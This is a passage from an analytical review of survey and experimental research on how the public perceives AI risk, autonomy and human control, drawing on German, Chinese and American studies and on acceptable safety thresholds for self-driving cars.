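The risk ratings do not fill this gap, because they seem to combine probability and severity in unknown proportions. Participants rated AI writing the news independently as riskier (50) than AI destroying humanity (42), which makes little sense as a judgment of severity alone. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) put the same scenarios to 119 academic AI researchers. These experts gave the destruction of humanity a value of −81 but a risk score of only 31, presumably because they thought it very unlikely (−76).

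The experts differed from the public mainly in how likely they thought loss of human control was (−24, against +18 for the public). They also considered it less risky (44 against 57). They gave it a slightly worse value (−51 against −46), but this small difference means little because only about 25 experts rated each scenario. The experts seem to dislike the idea about as much as the public does.

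### Germany and China

The German results may not apply elsewhere. Brauner told PsyPost that the negative ratings might reflect "German Angst" or the choice of topics (*A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*). *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China, using the same 71 scenarios.

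German participants rated the scenario in which humans can no longer control AI at 70 for risk and −67 for value, while Chinese participants rated it at 7 and −4. The Chinese participants also thought the scenario less likely, which could explain some of the difference in risk but should not explain the difference in value, since participants had to assume that it would happen. All the Chinese participants who rated criminal misuse gave it the highest possible risk score, so they did not dismiss every danger.

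These figures are uncertain, however, because the researchers recruited participants through their own social networks and only about a dozen people in each group rated any one scenario. The German group rated the risk of AI that increases social justice at 83, compared with 28 in the larger German survey. Comparisons that combine all the scenarios are more reliable, though the participants were still mostly young and well educated.

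In those comparisons, the German participants gave benefit much more weight than risk (0.715 against −0.337), but the Chinese participants weighted the two about equally (0.484 against −0.463). People may therefore not always give benefit more weight when they judge AI. The role of likelihood may vary too. Participants who thought the scenarios more likely also tended to think them riskier, with a correlation of 0.65 in the Chinese group, 0.26 in the small German group and 0.21 in the large German survey.

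Countries may differ in their views of AI for reasons other than feelings about control. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. They could predict differences between countries using the psychological traits people thought each job required and whether people thought AI could have those traits. Someone who doubts that AI can have the traits a judge needs may object to an AI judge because they expect it to do the job badly, however much control humans keep.

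### Unintended consequences

In the United States, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, studied views of the people who develop AI. They asked national samples of more than 1,500 adults in 2024 and again in 2025 to rate AI science and its scientists on 13 items, and compared the answers with ratings of science in general. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are more favourable. These are some of the results for 2025:

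| Item | AI science | Science in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Benefits me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Shares my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Catches mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Takes responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 |

AI scored below science in general by similar amounts on unintended consequences, trust, personal benefit and shared values. Walter and colleagues attribute the more negative view of AI to the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. That item was AI's lowest score in both years, but science in general also scored poorly on it.

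The complaint about unintended consequences is also ambiguous. It suggests a lack of human control, because the scientists failed to steer the outcome, but anyone who expects AI research to have bad side effects is also predicting harm. The item about catching mistakes is closer to human control in the sense of being able to correct AI, and Americans rated AI scientists almost as well on it as other scientists. However, a scientist who corrects mistakes in research may still be unable to stop a system that is already in use.

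The researchers also tested which beliefs were associated with support for federal funding of AI research. In 2025, perceived benefit was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31. Prudence, the group of items that includes unintended consequences, had a coefficient of 0.12. Belief that the field corrects itself had no detectable relationship with support (−0.01).

### Feeling in control of AI

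Few of these surveys measure personal control directly. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies of narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, mostly in health, consumer behaviour and finance. It highlights familiarity, trust and privacy as the main influences on risk perception, not control or choice. Trust in whoever runs a system may stand in for human control in some of this work. The review also found little systematic research on how people come to see AI as risky.

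Liang and Du (2026), in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, measured personal control among 548 students of the humanities and social sciences in China. For example, they asked students whether AI-related changes affecting their studies and careers were beyond their control. Students who felt more in control saw AI as less of a threat, but the relationship was weak. With the other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived control was associated with a decrease of 0.135 standard deviations in perceived threat.

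The belief that effort spent adapting to AI would not pay off mattered more (0.341), as did having more work than one could manage, which had a total effect of 0.494, including its influence through the other beliefs. Adding perceived control to a model that already included all the other factors raised the explained variation in threat only from 41.9% to 42.9%.

"Threat" in this study meant damage to the students' own prospects, such as fewer job opportunities, so the result fits the prediction reading.

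Studies of people's general sense of control give even less support to the idea. In the large German survey, confidence in one's ability to handle difficult situations was unrelated to any of the ratings of AI. *From Locus of Control to Fear* measured how far 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults, most of them young, believed that their own actions determined what happened to them. This belief had no direct relationship with fear of AI and autonomous robots, but it had indirect relationships in opposite directions. People who held it more strongly worried more about future uncertainty, which was associated with greater fear, but they were less likely to be paralysed by uncertainty, which was associated with less fear.

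People's general sense of control is a poor measure of how controllable they think AI is. Someone can feel in charge of their life and still think that nobody could stop a powerful AI system.

Greater predictability may not reassure people. *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe, 2026), a Japanese survey of how the public perceives the risks of developing and using AI, found that people who pictured AI as making decisions according to rules were more concerned about unforeseen risks. A machine that follows rules has little autonomy in the everyday sense, but people may worry that it will fail in situations its rules don't cover.

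### Separating control and choice from harm

In none of these surveys did the same people rate AI systems on all four of controllability, voluntariness, probability of harm and severity, so there are no estimates of how much control and choice matter when probability and severity are held constant.

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 risks on nine characteristics, including dread and whether people are exposed voluntarily. But the set treats AI as a single risk, and one average for all of AI cannot show whether people fear a system less when they chose it than when a benefits office uses it on them.

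*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) suggests that better measurement is possible. The study used nine standard ratings for Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed their own factor, separate from dread. People can evidently distinguish these characteristics from fear, at least for some hazards. But ratings of the two characteristics were still correlated, so they would not easily show which one mattered.

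*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, measures concern separately from estimates of harm. Experts rated the likelihood and severity of AI risks in their own field, then all chose the three areas of risk that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th out of 24 as a concern but only 20th for severity. The study suggests that experts may have picked risks that were prominent outside their own field, or that they cared about something the severity scale did not capture. The second explanation would fit the weighting interpretation, but a less severe risk can also deserve more concern because it is more likely.

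Sjöberg's doubt about the direction of causation also applies to these surveys, which only correlate one opinion with another. Liang and Du treated perceived control as a cause of perceived threat, but a student who already expects AI to ruin their career may conclude from this that they have no control over the situation.

The wording of questions can make the problem worse. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, asked people whether they felt powerless "because of AI" and whether they were scared "because of AI", so agreeing with either item meant attributing the feeling to AI. Someone who blames AI for one trouble may readily blame it for another, even if feeling powerless did not cause the fear.

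Adding questions about probability and severity would help but not solve the problem, because people's answers are imprecise. In the German survey, participants gave 75 ratings of AI and answered other questions in about ten minutes. Suppose the prediction reading is entirely correct, and lack of control increases concern only by making people expect more harm. Suppose also that control has a correlation of −0.6 with expected harm, and expected harm has a correlation of 0.8 with concern. If half the variation in the harm ratings is random error, a regression that includes both control and those ratings will still give control a coefficient of about −0.29, even though its true effect with expected harm held constant is zero. Researchers could easily mistake that coefficient for evidence that people care about control for its own sake.

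## Experiments that vary how independently an AI acts

Unlike surveys, experiments can establish the direction of cause. If researchers randomly assign people to read about either an independent machine or an obedient one, any reliable difference in their answers must come from the descriptions. It is harder to tell which part of a description made the difference, because a machine that acts on its own may also seem cleverer, more human or less loyal to its user.

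### Robots that can disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. Some participants were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group found robots in general more threatening, had more negative attitudes to them and were more opposed to robotics research.

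The researchers measured realistic threats (to jobs, resources and safety) and identity threats (to what makes humans distinctive). Both helped explain why the autonomous robots increased opposition to research, but realistic threats were often the stronger mediator.

Realistic threat is close to expected harm. If people oppose research on disobedient robots because they think such robots will injure someone or take jobs, their opposition fits the prediction reading. Identity threat, the feeling that robots make people less special, doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It isn't a reaction to lack of control either, because a perfectly obedient robot could also cause it.

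The two groups also learned different things about how much control humans had over the robots. The robots in the video could both act alone and refuse orders, so the study cannot show which ability people found threatening. The two abilities don't always occur together. For example, a driverless car that always pulls over when its passenger tells it to is highly autonomous, but a human can still stop it.

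### An assistant that turns itself on

The experiments on Corion, the fictional assistant, come closer to varying autonomy alone. Pauketat and colleagues ran four of them with 2,702 American adults and preregistered their hypotheses. All participants read that Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

In Experiment 1, participants read seven statements about Corion and a short example. In one version, Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and acts completely independently of others. In the other, Corion "cannot turn themselves on ever" and does not act independently. In both versions of the example, a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room. The autonomous Corion turns itself on, abandons its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. The other Corion stays off until someone needs a new calculation.

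The autonomous Corion disobeys nobody, and there is no mention in the example or in the statements the researchers quote of whether a person could switch it off. The experiment therefore tests how people react to a machine that decides for itself what to do, which is not quite the same as a machine that nobody can stop.

The measure of threat averaged three ratings of how harmful AI is, including whether robots and AI may harm future generations. These questions were about AI in general, not Corion. The description of Corion had a very large effect on how autonomous it seemed (*d* = 3.20), so a weak description cannot explain the modest effect on the threat ratings (*d* = 0.28).

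Experiments 3 and 4 repeated the comparison with larger samples. Their published test results convert to effect sizes of about 0.24 and 0.11, respectively. The average across Experiments 1, 3 and 4, weighted by sample size, is about 0.17. At that size, a random reader of the autonomous version would give a higher harm rating than a random reader of the other version about 55% of the time, compared with 58% for Experiment 1 alone.

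### Support for bans

Autonomy did not significantly increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. In Experiment 1 the effect was 0.12, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect on bans as large as the effect on perceived harm. Experiment 4, with 1,451 people, gave a much more precise estimate, which was close to zero with a margin of error of roughly 0.1.

These results allow a rough test of the prediction reading. If autonomy affects support for bans only by making people expect more harm, its effect on support for bans should roughly equal its effect on perceived harm multiplied by the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans.

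| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived harm (*d*) | Correlation of harm with bans | Predicted effect on bans | Actual effect on bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The published tests for Experiments 3 and 4 report the size of the effect on support for bans but not its direction. Even so, the actual effect is no larger than the predicted one in any of the three experiments. If people gave the same harm more weight when a machine acted alone, as the weighting interpretation holds, support for bans should have risen by more than perceived harm could explain.

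The test may make the predicted effects too high, because anxiety could raise both perceived harm and support for bans. The questions about bans also had little to do with Corion. One asked about AI-enhanced humans and another about sentient AI, meaning AI that can sense and feel. Someone who disliked Corion's independence might see no reason to ban either.

This may be why autonomy increased opposition to research in Złotowski and colleagues' study but not support for bans here. Their participants gave their views on robotics research just after watching robots, so the question matched what they had seen. The robots could also disregard commands, which is a more obvious reason to stop the research than an assistant's ability to read about the weather.

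### Autonomy and the appearance of a mind

The few sentences describing Corion as autonomous strongly increased the impression that it had a mind (*d* = 1.47) and could feel (*d* = 1.30), though they mentioned no feelings. Participants who read them also gave more support to treating AI with moral consideration, with effects of 0.44 and 0.33 on two measures, both larger than the slight increase in perceived harm from AI. All participants also read a story in which Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime, which may have encouraged some of this support.

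People may find a machine with a mind of its own eerie no matter how well humans control it. The researchers compared autonomy with sentience, which helps test this idea.

In Experiment 2, 256 people read that Corion either could or could not feel. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the cool breeze and was content for a long time afterwards. This description increased perceived harm (*d* = 0.32) and support for bans (*d* = 0.30). It also raised ratings of Corion's autonomy by 37 points out of 100. Participants seem to have assumed that a machine with feelings would act on its own, so the increase in perceived harm could have come from either sentience or autonomy.

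Experiments 3 and 4 separated the effects of autonomy and sentience by describing Corion to each participant as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience now had no detectable effect on perceived harm, while autonomy still increased it. But sentience had a much stronger effect than autonomy on whether Corion seemed to have a mind. In Experiment 3, sentience accounted for 61% of the variation in those ratings once the effect of autonomy was set aside, and the equivalent figure for autonomy was 14%.

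The sentient Corion was not the more threatening one, which suggests that people react to something more specific about autonomy than the appearance of a mind, such as a machine's pursuit of its own goals. Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT's release, and Pauketat and colleagues note that the change in news coverage could also explain why sentience no longer increased perceived harm. Their labels, "autonomy" and "sentience", might also have confused people who see the two as inseparable, but sentience still had no effect when the researchers removed the labels in Experiment 4.

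The researchers also pooled 42 effects from the four experiments and found a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70). These averages cover seven outcomes, including how autonomous, sentient and mindful Corion seemed, and those ratings changed far more than perceived harm did. The averages therefore do not show that people fear a sentient AI more than an autonomous one.

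Capability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The two versions of Corion had the same skills, but the one that chooses its own reading may seem cleverer than the one that waits to be given a sum. Capability can itself be threatening, at least in a robot that looks human. In an experiment by Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues, people found robots more threatening after watching a video of a human-like android that could supposedly outperform humans.

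### Whose interests the AI serves

The four studies in *Suspicious of AI?*, with 1,897 participants in total, varied autonomy in more ordinary products. Participants answered questions about conspiracy beliefs, including the beliefs that governments or corporations use AI to control society and that AI itself is trying to control humanity.

The first was a survey of 300 Americans. Those who saw AI as more autonomous were more likely to hold conspiracy beliefs about it (a correlation of 0.32), while those who saw it as more intelligent were not significantly more likely to. Perceived autonomy still predicted these beliefs after controlling for perceived intelligence.

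The survey also tested possible mediators of the link between autonomy and conspiracy beliefs. Worry that AI would harm society explained part of the link (an indirect effect of 0.107), while the feeling that AI had made one's own life uncontrollable explained much less (0.031). Most participants reported little loss of personal control, with an average of about 2 on a seven-point scale, so people can evidently worry about autonomous AI without feeling that they have lost control of their own lives.

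The other three studies were experiments. Participants in Studies 2 and 4 read about ShopWise, which recommends products in a shopping app, and those in Study 3 read about ChatBanker, a chatbot in a banking app. The low-autonomy version needed instructions or information from the user, and the high-autonomy version did not. The descriptions also varied whether the system aimed to maximise the interests of its users (high interdependence) or those of the company behind it (low interdependence). All ratings in this table are on seven-point scales.

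| Study | Change in the description | Conspiracy beliefs | Threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, ShopWise | Low to high autonomy | 2.83 to 3.74 | 2.66 to 3.31 |
| 2, ShopWise | Serves users to serves developers | 2.97 to 3.61 | 2.82 to 3.16 |
| 3, ChatBanker | Low to high autonomy | 2.59 to 3.13 | 2.98 to 3.19 |
| 3, ChatBanker | Serves users to serves bank | 2.60 to 3.10 | 2.80 to 3.35 |
| 4, ShopWise, US and China | Low to high autonomy | 2.73 to 3.43 | 2.76 to 3.24 |
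| 4, ShopWise, US and China | Serves users to serves developers | 2.70 to 3.45 | 2.51 to 3.48 |

Both changes increased conspiracy beliefs in every experiment. Study 4 included 400 American and 397 Chinese participants. Autonomy had a similar effect in the two countries, but whose interests the system served mattered much more in China.

In Study 4, having the app serve its developers raised perceived threat by almost a full point, twice as much as autonomy did. An app that serves its developers is still under human control, so people apparently take little comfort in human control when the person in control has different interests.

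In Study 2, participants also thought the more autonomous ShopWise was less aligned with its users' interests (3.60 against 4.02), although the descriptions varied autonomy and alignment independently. American participants in Study 4 showed the same pattern, but Chinese participants did not. People who suspect that an autonomous system works for someone else have a reason to expect harm from it.

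Privacy is another reason. The less autonomous ChatBanker needed customers to enter information before it could give personal answers, but the more autonomous one did not, which implies that it already had their information from another source. The researchers acknowledge that they built the threat of autonomy around privacy, so the results may not apply to other fears, such as losing jobs.

Perceived threat to society helped to explain the effect of autonomy in Studies 2 and 4 but not in Study 3, where the two versions of ChatBanker differed only slightly in perceived autonomy. The researchers therefore pooled all four studies. Their table of pooled results seems to have swapped the labels for autonomy and interdependence, since the signs contradict every individual study. With those labels swapped back, the effect of autonomy through perceived threat is 0.084 and the remaining effect is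 0.156. Perceived threat therefore explains about a third of the total effect of autonomy and more than half of the total effect of interdependence.

The unexplained two thirds do not clearly support the weighting reading, because a conspiracy belief is about what AI is doing or what powerful people are doing with it, not how heavily someone counts a given harm. Anyone who thinks a shopping app helps governments control society already expects harm from the app, whether or not they agree that they are worried about society.

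### Cleaning robots and cars

Rahman, Babiker and colleagues varied both the level of automation and the stakes in *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*. This design can test whether people dislike machines that act alone even when little can go wrong. They surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 in the Arab Gulf states in late 2023. The low-stakes product was a cleaning robot and the high-stakes one was a smart car. Each either needed human guidance or worked largely by itself.

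Participants rated their concern about potential risks and their belief that the product would bring positive changes on scales from 1 to 6. They rated their concern about the product's ethical implications from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Robot, low automation | Robot, high automation | Car, low automation | Car, high automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: risks | 2.60 | 2.63 | 4.44 | 5.16 |
| UK: positive changes | 4.17 | 4.66 | 3.68 | 3.20 |
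| UK: ethical concern | 2.90 | 3.05 | 5.18 | 6.49 |
| Gulf: risks | 3.42 | 3.35 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Gulf: positive changes | 4.66 | 4.85 | 4.47 | 4.44 |
| Gulf: ethical concern | 4.83 | 4.48 | 5.54 | 5.76 |

British participants were no more worried about a robot that cleaned by itself than about one that needed guidance, and they expected more benefit from the one that cleaned by itself. For cars, automation raised their concern about risks by 0.72 points and lowered the benefit they expected by about half a point. Participants in the Gulf showed a similar but weaker pattern.

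A fixed dislike of automation would have added about the same amount of concern to both products. The prediction reading easily explains the difference, since a mistake by a cleaning robot leaves a dirty floor and a mistake by a car can kill someone. The weighting reading can explain it too. If people count harm from an automatic machine one and a half times as heavily, an expected loss of £2 from the robot would feel like £3 and one of £200 from the car would feel like £300, so automation would add far more concern about the car. The study provides little evidence about the imposition reading, because it did not vary whether people had chosen the product.

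People do not necessarily want as much control as possible. In a study reported by PsyPost, people were more willing to support technologies that let humans and machines share decisions than ones under full AI or full human control. They may value what a machine can do for them while worrying about what else it might do. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, investigated such mixed feelings in an experiment on robot autonomy with 163 German students. They call the conflict between strong positive and strong negative evaluations ambivalence. A scale that measures only threat would miss the positive evaluations.

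In the British ratings of the two cars, automation increased ethical concern by 1.31 points. Rahman and colleagues used regression to estimate how ethical concern varied with perceived risks and positive changes for each car. Applied to the differences in those perceptions between the two cars, their coefficients predict an increase of about 1 point. Perceived risks and benefits can account for roughly three quarters of the extra ethical concern.

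The remaining 0.3 points could reflect an objection to giving up control of the car, but random error in the ratings could leave a remainder of that size even if people cared only about harm and benefit. Each rating came from a single question, and answers to the one about risks could mix dislike of automation with an estimate of danger. The researchers also told participants that errors by a high-stakes system would have serious consequences, but not how often either car would make them, so participants could have assumed that the car with less human guidance would crash more often.

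## Tests in which the machine is as safe as the human

Rahman and colleagues left their participants to guess how often each car would make a mistake, but other researchers have told participants the rate. If people believe that a self-driving car and a human-driven car are equally likely to crash, and that their crashes are equally bad, the prediction reading cannot explain any extra concern about the self-driving car. Studies that present the two cars as equally safe therefore test the claim most directly.

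Cars suit these tests better than most uses of AI, because people know human driving well and governments count the deaths it causes. Even if self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers on average, their worst outcome may be larger, because a software fault or a hacker could affect thousands of them at once.

### Acceptable death rates in South Korea and China

*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent, 2020) measured how safe self-driving cars would have to be for people to accept them. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. The analysis covers 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China.

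The questions about deaths used eight rates, from 1 death a year per 1,000 people to 1 per 10 million. For each rate, participants chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers counted "easy" and "fully" as acceptance and fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each rate. For deaths in South Korea, the curves were:

- human-driven cars: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(death rate) − 0.891
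- self-driving cars: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(death rate) − 0.752

Liu and colleagues then used the curves to find the death rate that a given share of people would accept. For half of the Korean participants to accept human-driven cars, the natural logarithm of the death rate comes to about −11.5, which is 1.0 death per 100,000 people a year. For self-driving cars it comes to about −13.0, or 0.22 deaths per 100,000. Self-driving cars would therefore have to be about 4.6 times as safe as human-driven cars for half of the participants to accept them.

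That ratio makes the disagreement look larger than it is. At 1.0 death per 100,000, the curves imply that 50% of Koreans accept human-driven cars and 35% accept self-driving ones. This 15-point gap corresponds to a more than fourfold difference in death rates because acceptance rises so slowly with safety. Making a self-driving car ten times safer persuades only another 22% of participants to accept it.

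The researchers repeated the exercise for injuries and property damage, and averaged the ratios over levels of acceptance from 30% to 80%.

| Harm | Times as safe, South Korea | Times as safe, China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The Chinese figure for deaths comes from an earlier study of the same 499 people in Tianjin. It is less reliable than it looks, because it is based partly on death rates lower than any in the questionnaire. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) describes the researchers' resulting proposal to treat self-driving cars as tolerable once they are four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

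The answers also give some evidence about the form of the objection. If people multiplied the harm from self-driving cars by a constant *w*, the ratio between the two acceptable rates would be the same at every level of acceptance. If they added a fixed objection *k*, the difference between the rates would be the same instead. These are the figures for deaths per 100,000 people in South Korea:

| Share accepting | Human-driven | Self-driving | Difference | Ratio |
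|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 0.086 | 0.0098 | 0.076 | 8.7 |

Neither the ratio nor the difference is constant, but the ratio only roughly triples while the difference shrinks by a factor of 46, so multiplication describes the answers much better than addition. However, disbelief can also act as a multiplier. Someone who suspects that the true death rate is 4.6 times the stated one will give the same answers as someone who believes the stated rate and weighs each death 4.6 times as heavily.

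Liu and colleagues suggest that people demand more of self-driving cars because the cars seem new and less controllable, and they cite the psychometric studies in support. But they did not ask participants how controllable either kind of car was. Participants may instead have thought that a new technology ought to do better than the one it replaces. The self-driving group also read that self-driving cars would provide daily transport in the future, which could have suggested to them that nobody would have a choice.

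The limits participants gave are a poor guide to what people tolerate. South Korea's actual death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, more than eight times what half of the participants would accept even from human drivers. Comparing the two groups is more useful, since a general tendency to answer strictly should affect both.

### Equally safe taxis

In two further experiments, Liu and colleagues asked 292 students in China and 273 in South Korea to imagine taking a taxi. Some read about a human taxi driver and others about a self-driving car, each with "the average safety performance of all human drivers". The students then rated their fear and dread, their trust in the driving, and how acceptable the risks of the trip were. Those in South Korea also rated their willingness to ride.

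This comparison isolates human control better than one between a self-driving car and a car that the participant drives. Both groups had chosen to take a taxi and neither would be steering, so choice and personal control were roughly equal. The groups differed in whether a human controlled the car, because the self-driving taxi had no steering wheel or pedals and nobody on board could intervene.

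In a final study, 120 other Koreans rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average human driver. All these ratings are on scales from 1 to 10.

| Korean ratings | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
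| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

People who were told that the two taxis were equally safe still found the self-driving one less acceptable than the one with a human driver. The Chinese students and the Koreans reacted in much the same way. The self-driving taxi caused far more fear and dread, with effect sizes of roughly 1.0 in China and 1.4 in South Korea. The effect on acceptance of the risk was smaller, at about 0.3.

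Lower trust helped to explain why participants found the risk less acceptable, but negative feeling did not. Trust accounted for 0.22 of the 0.56-point fall in acceptance in South Korea and 0.48 of the 0.73-point fall in China. Both factors helped to explain the 1.48-point fall in willingness to ride. Negative feeling accounted for 1.19 points and trust for 0.39, which add up to slightly more than the whole fall.

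The trust question asked how much participants trusted the "driving performance" of the driver or the car, which is close to asking how likely a crash is. Anyone who fully believed that the two performed equally well should have trusted them equally. The lower trust in the car therefore looks a lot like disbelief, which fits the prediction reading.

The dread is harder to explain that way, because it made people less willing to ride without making the risk seem less acceptable. A passenger may agree that a trip is safe enough and still not want to be frightened during it.

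The researchers did not assign trust or dread at random, so the mediation analysis does not establish that they caused the fall in acceptance. Some of the fall also remained unexplained. In China the unexplained part was 0.49 points, as large as the part that trust explained. It was not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect.

Participants may also have doubted the safety figure for the safer taxi. They trusted its driving about as much as a human driver's, though it was described as five times as safe. They also found it about as acceptable as the human driver, in line with the ratio from the street survey, but they dreaded it much more. Cutting the stated danger by four fifths removed only about a third of the extra dread. If that dread were simply expected harm multiplied by some weight, it should have fallen much further. Part of it seems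 to be a fixed reaction to riding in a machine, though the ratings are too crude to prove this, and the students who rated the safer taxi were a separate sample, not randomly assigned alongside the others.

### Comparing the car with one's own driving

People who drive have another reason to demand extra safety. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found in *How safe is safe enough?* that people overestimate how safely they drive. In *Who's afraid of driverless cars?*, an extract published by Inverse, Bonnefon explains that a car slightly safer than the average driver is no safer for someone who drives much better than average, as most people think they do. A driver who believes they crash half as often as average will want a car more than twice as safe as the average driver.

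A driver can reason this way without disliking the loss of control. The driver is comparing two amounts of expected harm and has misjudged one of them. This mistake may be common, since Huseyin (2025) reports in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* that 73% of more than 1,000 drivers would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems.

But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. People in the 2021 research also required a self-driving car to be safer than another person driving them, and their own skill is irrelevant to that comparison. Shariff and colleagues ran three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute the high demands to overconfidence and algorithm aversion, a preference for humans over algorithms that perform as well or better, and found both hard to overcome.

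### Whether anyone can take over

A better test of control would keep the car and its crash rate the same and vary only whether the rider can take over. Several researchers have come close to this. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) suggests that passengers may perceive more risk than drivers because they cannot intervene and because they may not understand what the car is doing. A rider with a stop button could still find the car confusing, so an experiment would have to vary control and understanding separately.

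*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways for a driver and a partly automated car to share the driving. Participants felt more in control with one, partly because they could override the car. When the steering wheel pushed against their intentions, they felt that the car was taking control from them rather than sharing it. The two arrangements also differed in steering and in how safe participants felt, so a preference for one would not show that people value an override for its own sake.

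Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 people in the UK in late 2021 for *Driverless Futures?*. About 80%, drivers and non-drivers alike, wanted someone in a self-driving vehicle to be able to take over, but 69% worried that riders might not react fast enough when prompted. Many respondents must therefore have wanted a human to be able to take over while doubting that this would work in an emergency.

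This is some of the better evidence that people value control for more than the harm it prevents. One respondent wrote that nothing is worse than "being in a car and having no control over it". But a slow human backup may still seem safer than none, and it could help when danger develops gradually, such as when a car is heading into a flooded road.

### Riders and pedestrians

People who get into a driverless taxi choose the risk, unlike pedestrians who cross in front of one. If lack of choice increases concern, people should object more to meeting these cars on the street than to riding in them. But in the British survey, 58% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving vehicle and 55% with sharing the road with one.

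The comparison is loose, because a passenger depends on the car for the whole journey while another road user is near it for a few seconds. Similar discomfort about a much briefer exposure could even mean that people mind the unchosen risk more per second. Tennant and colleagues did not ask how likely people thought an accident was in either case.

When respondents imagined crossing a suburban road on foot, 62% felt more comfortable with a human-driven vehicle and 25% with a self-driving one. Responses were much more evenly divided when they imagined cycling on a narrow street, though cyclists don't choose the exposure either. Communication may explain some of the difference. Among respondents asked about zebra crossings, 51% thought pedestrians would want to communicate with a self-driving vehicle as they do with a driver. Pedestrians may want control over the encounter, or assurance that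 the car has seen them.

Two thirds of people (66%) also agreed that self-driving vehicles should only arrive with the support of a clear majority of the public. This fits the view that people object to having the risk imposed on them, although a majority vote would not give each pedestrian a choice. Most people (61%) wanted the vehicles to be much safer than the safest human driver or never to cause a serious collision. But the demand for safety was not a good measure of unease, since 76% of those who set a low standard were uncomfortable about riding. Some of them seem to have disliked the idea too much to care how safe the vehicles were.

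### Nuclear power without its name

*Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,226 Americans that held the risk figures constant in another way. According to Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support*, participants used information about each power source's emissions and health risks to design a mix that would halve emissions from electricity by 2050. Half saw the names of the sources, such as wind, coal and nuclear, while the other half saw the same kind of risk information without the names.

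People who saw the names chose significantly less nuclear power. The researchers estimate that dread reduced the amount they chose by 40%. Without dread, nuclear power would have supplied over 25% of American electricity in their plans, which implies a share of about 15% with it. The difference is about 40 large reactors.

The experiment separates the stated risk from everything else that people associate with a technology. For nuclear power, that could include waste, weapons, radiation, past accidents and the feeling that nobody can control a meltdown. It could also include doubts about the figures, since the word "nuclear" may lead readers to assume that the real health risk is higher than stated. Attributing the whole difference to dread therefore probably overstates its effect.

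The same method would work for AI. One group could choose between transport services by their crash rates alone, and a second could also see which service had no human driver. To isolate the effect of control, a third group would be told only that nobody on board could stop the vehicle, not that a computer drove it. If the third group reacted as strongly as the second, lack of control would be a much more convincing explanation than a general dislike of AI.

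### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis have acquired a safety record since most of these experiments were run. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, compared its cars with human drivers over 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer crashes with injuries, which implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

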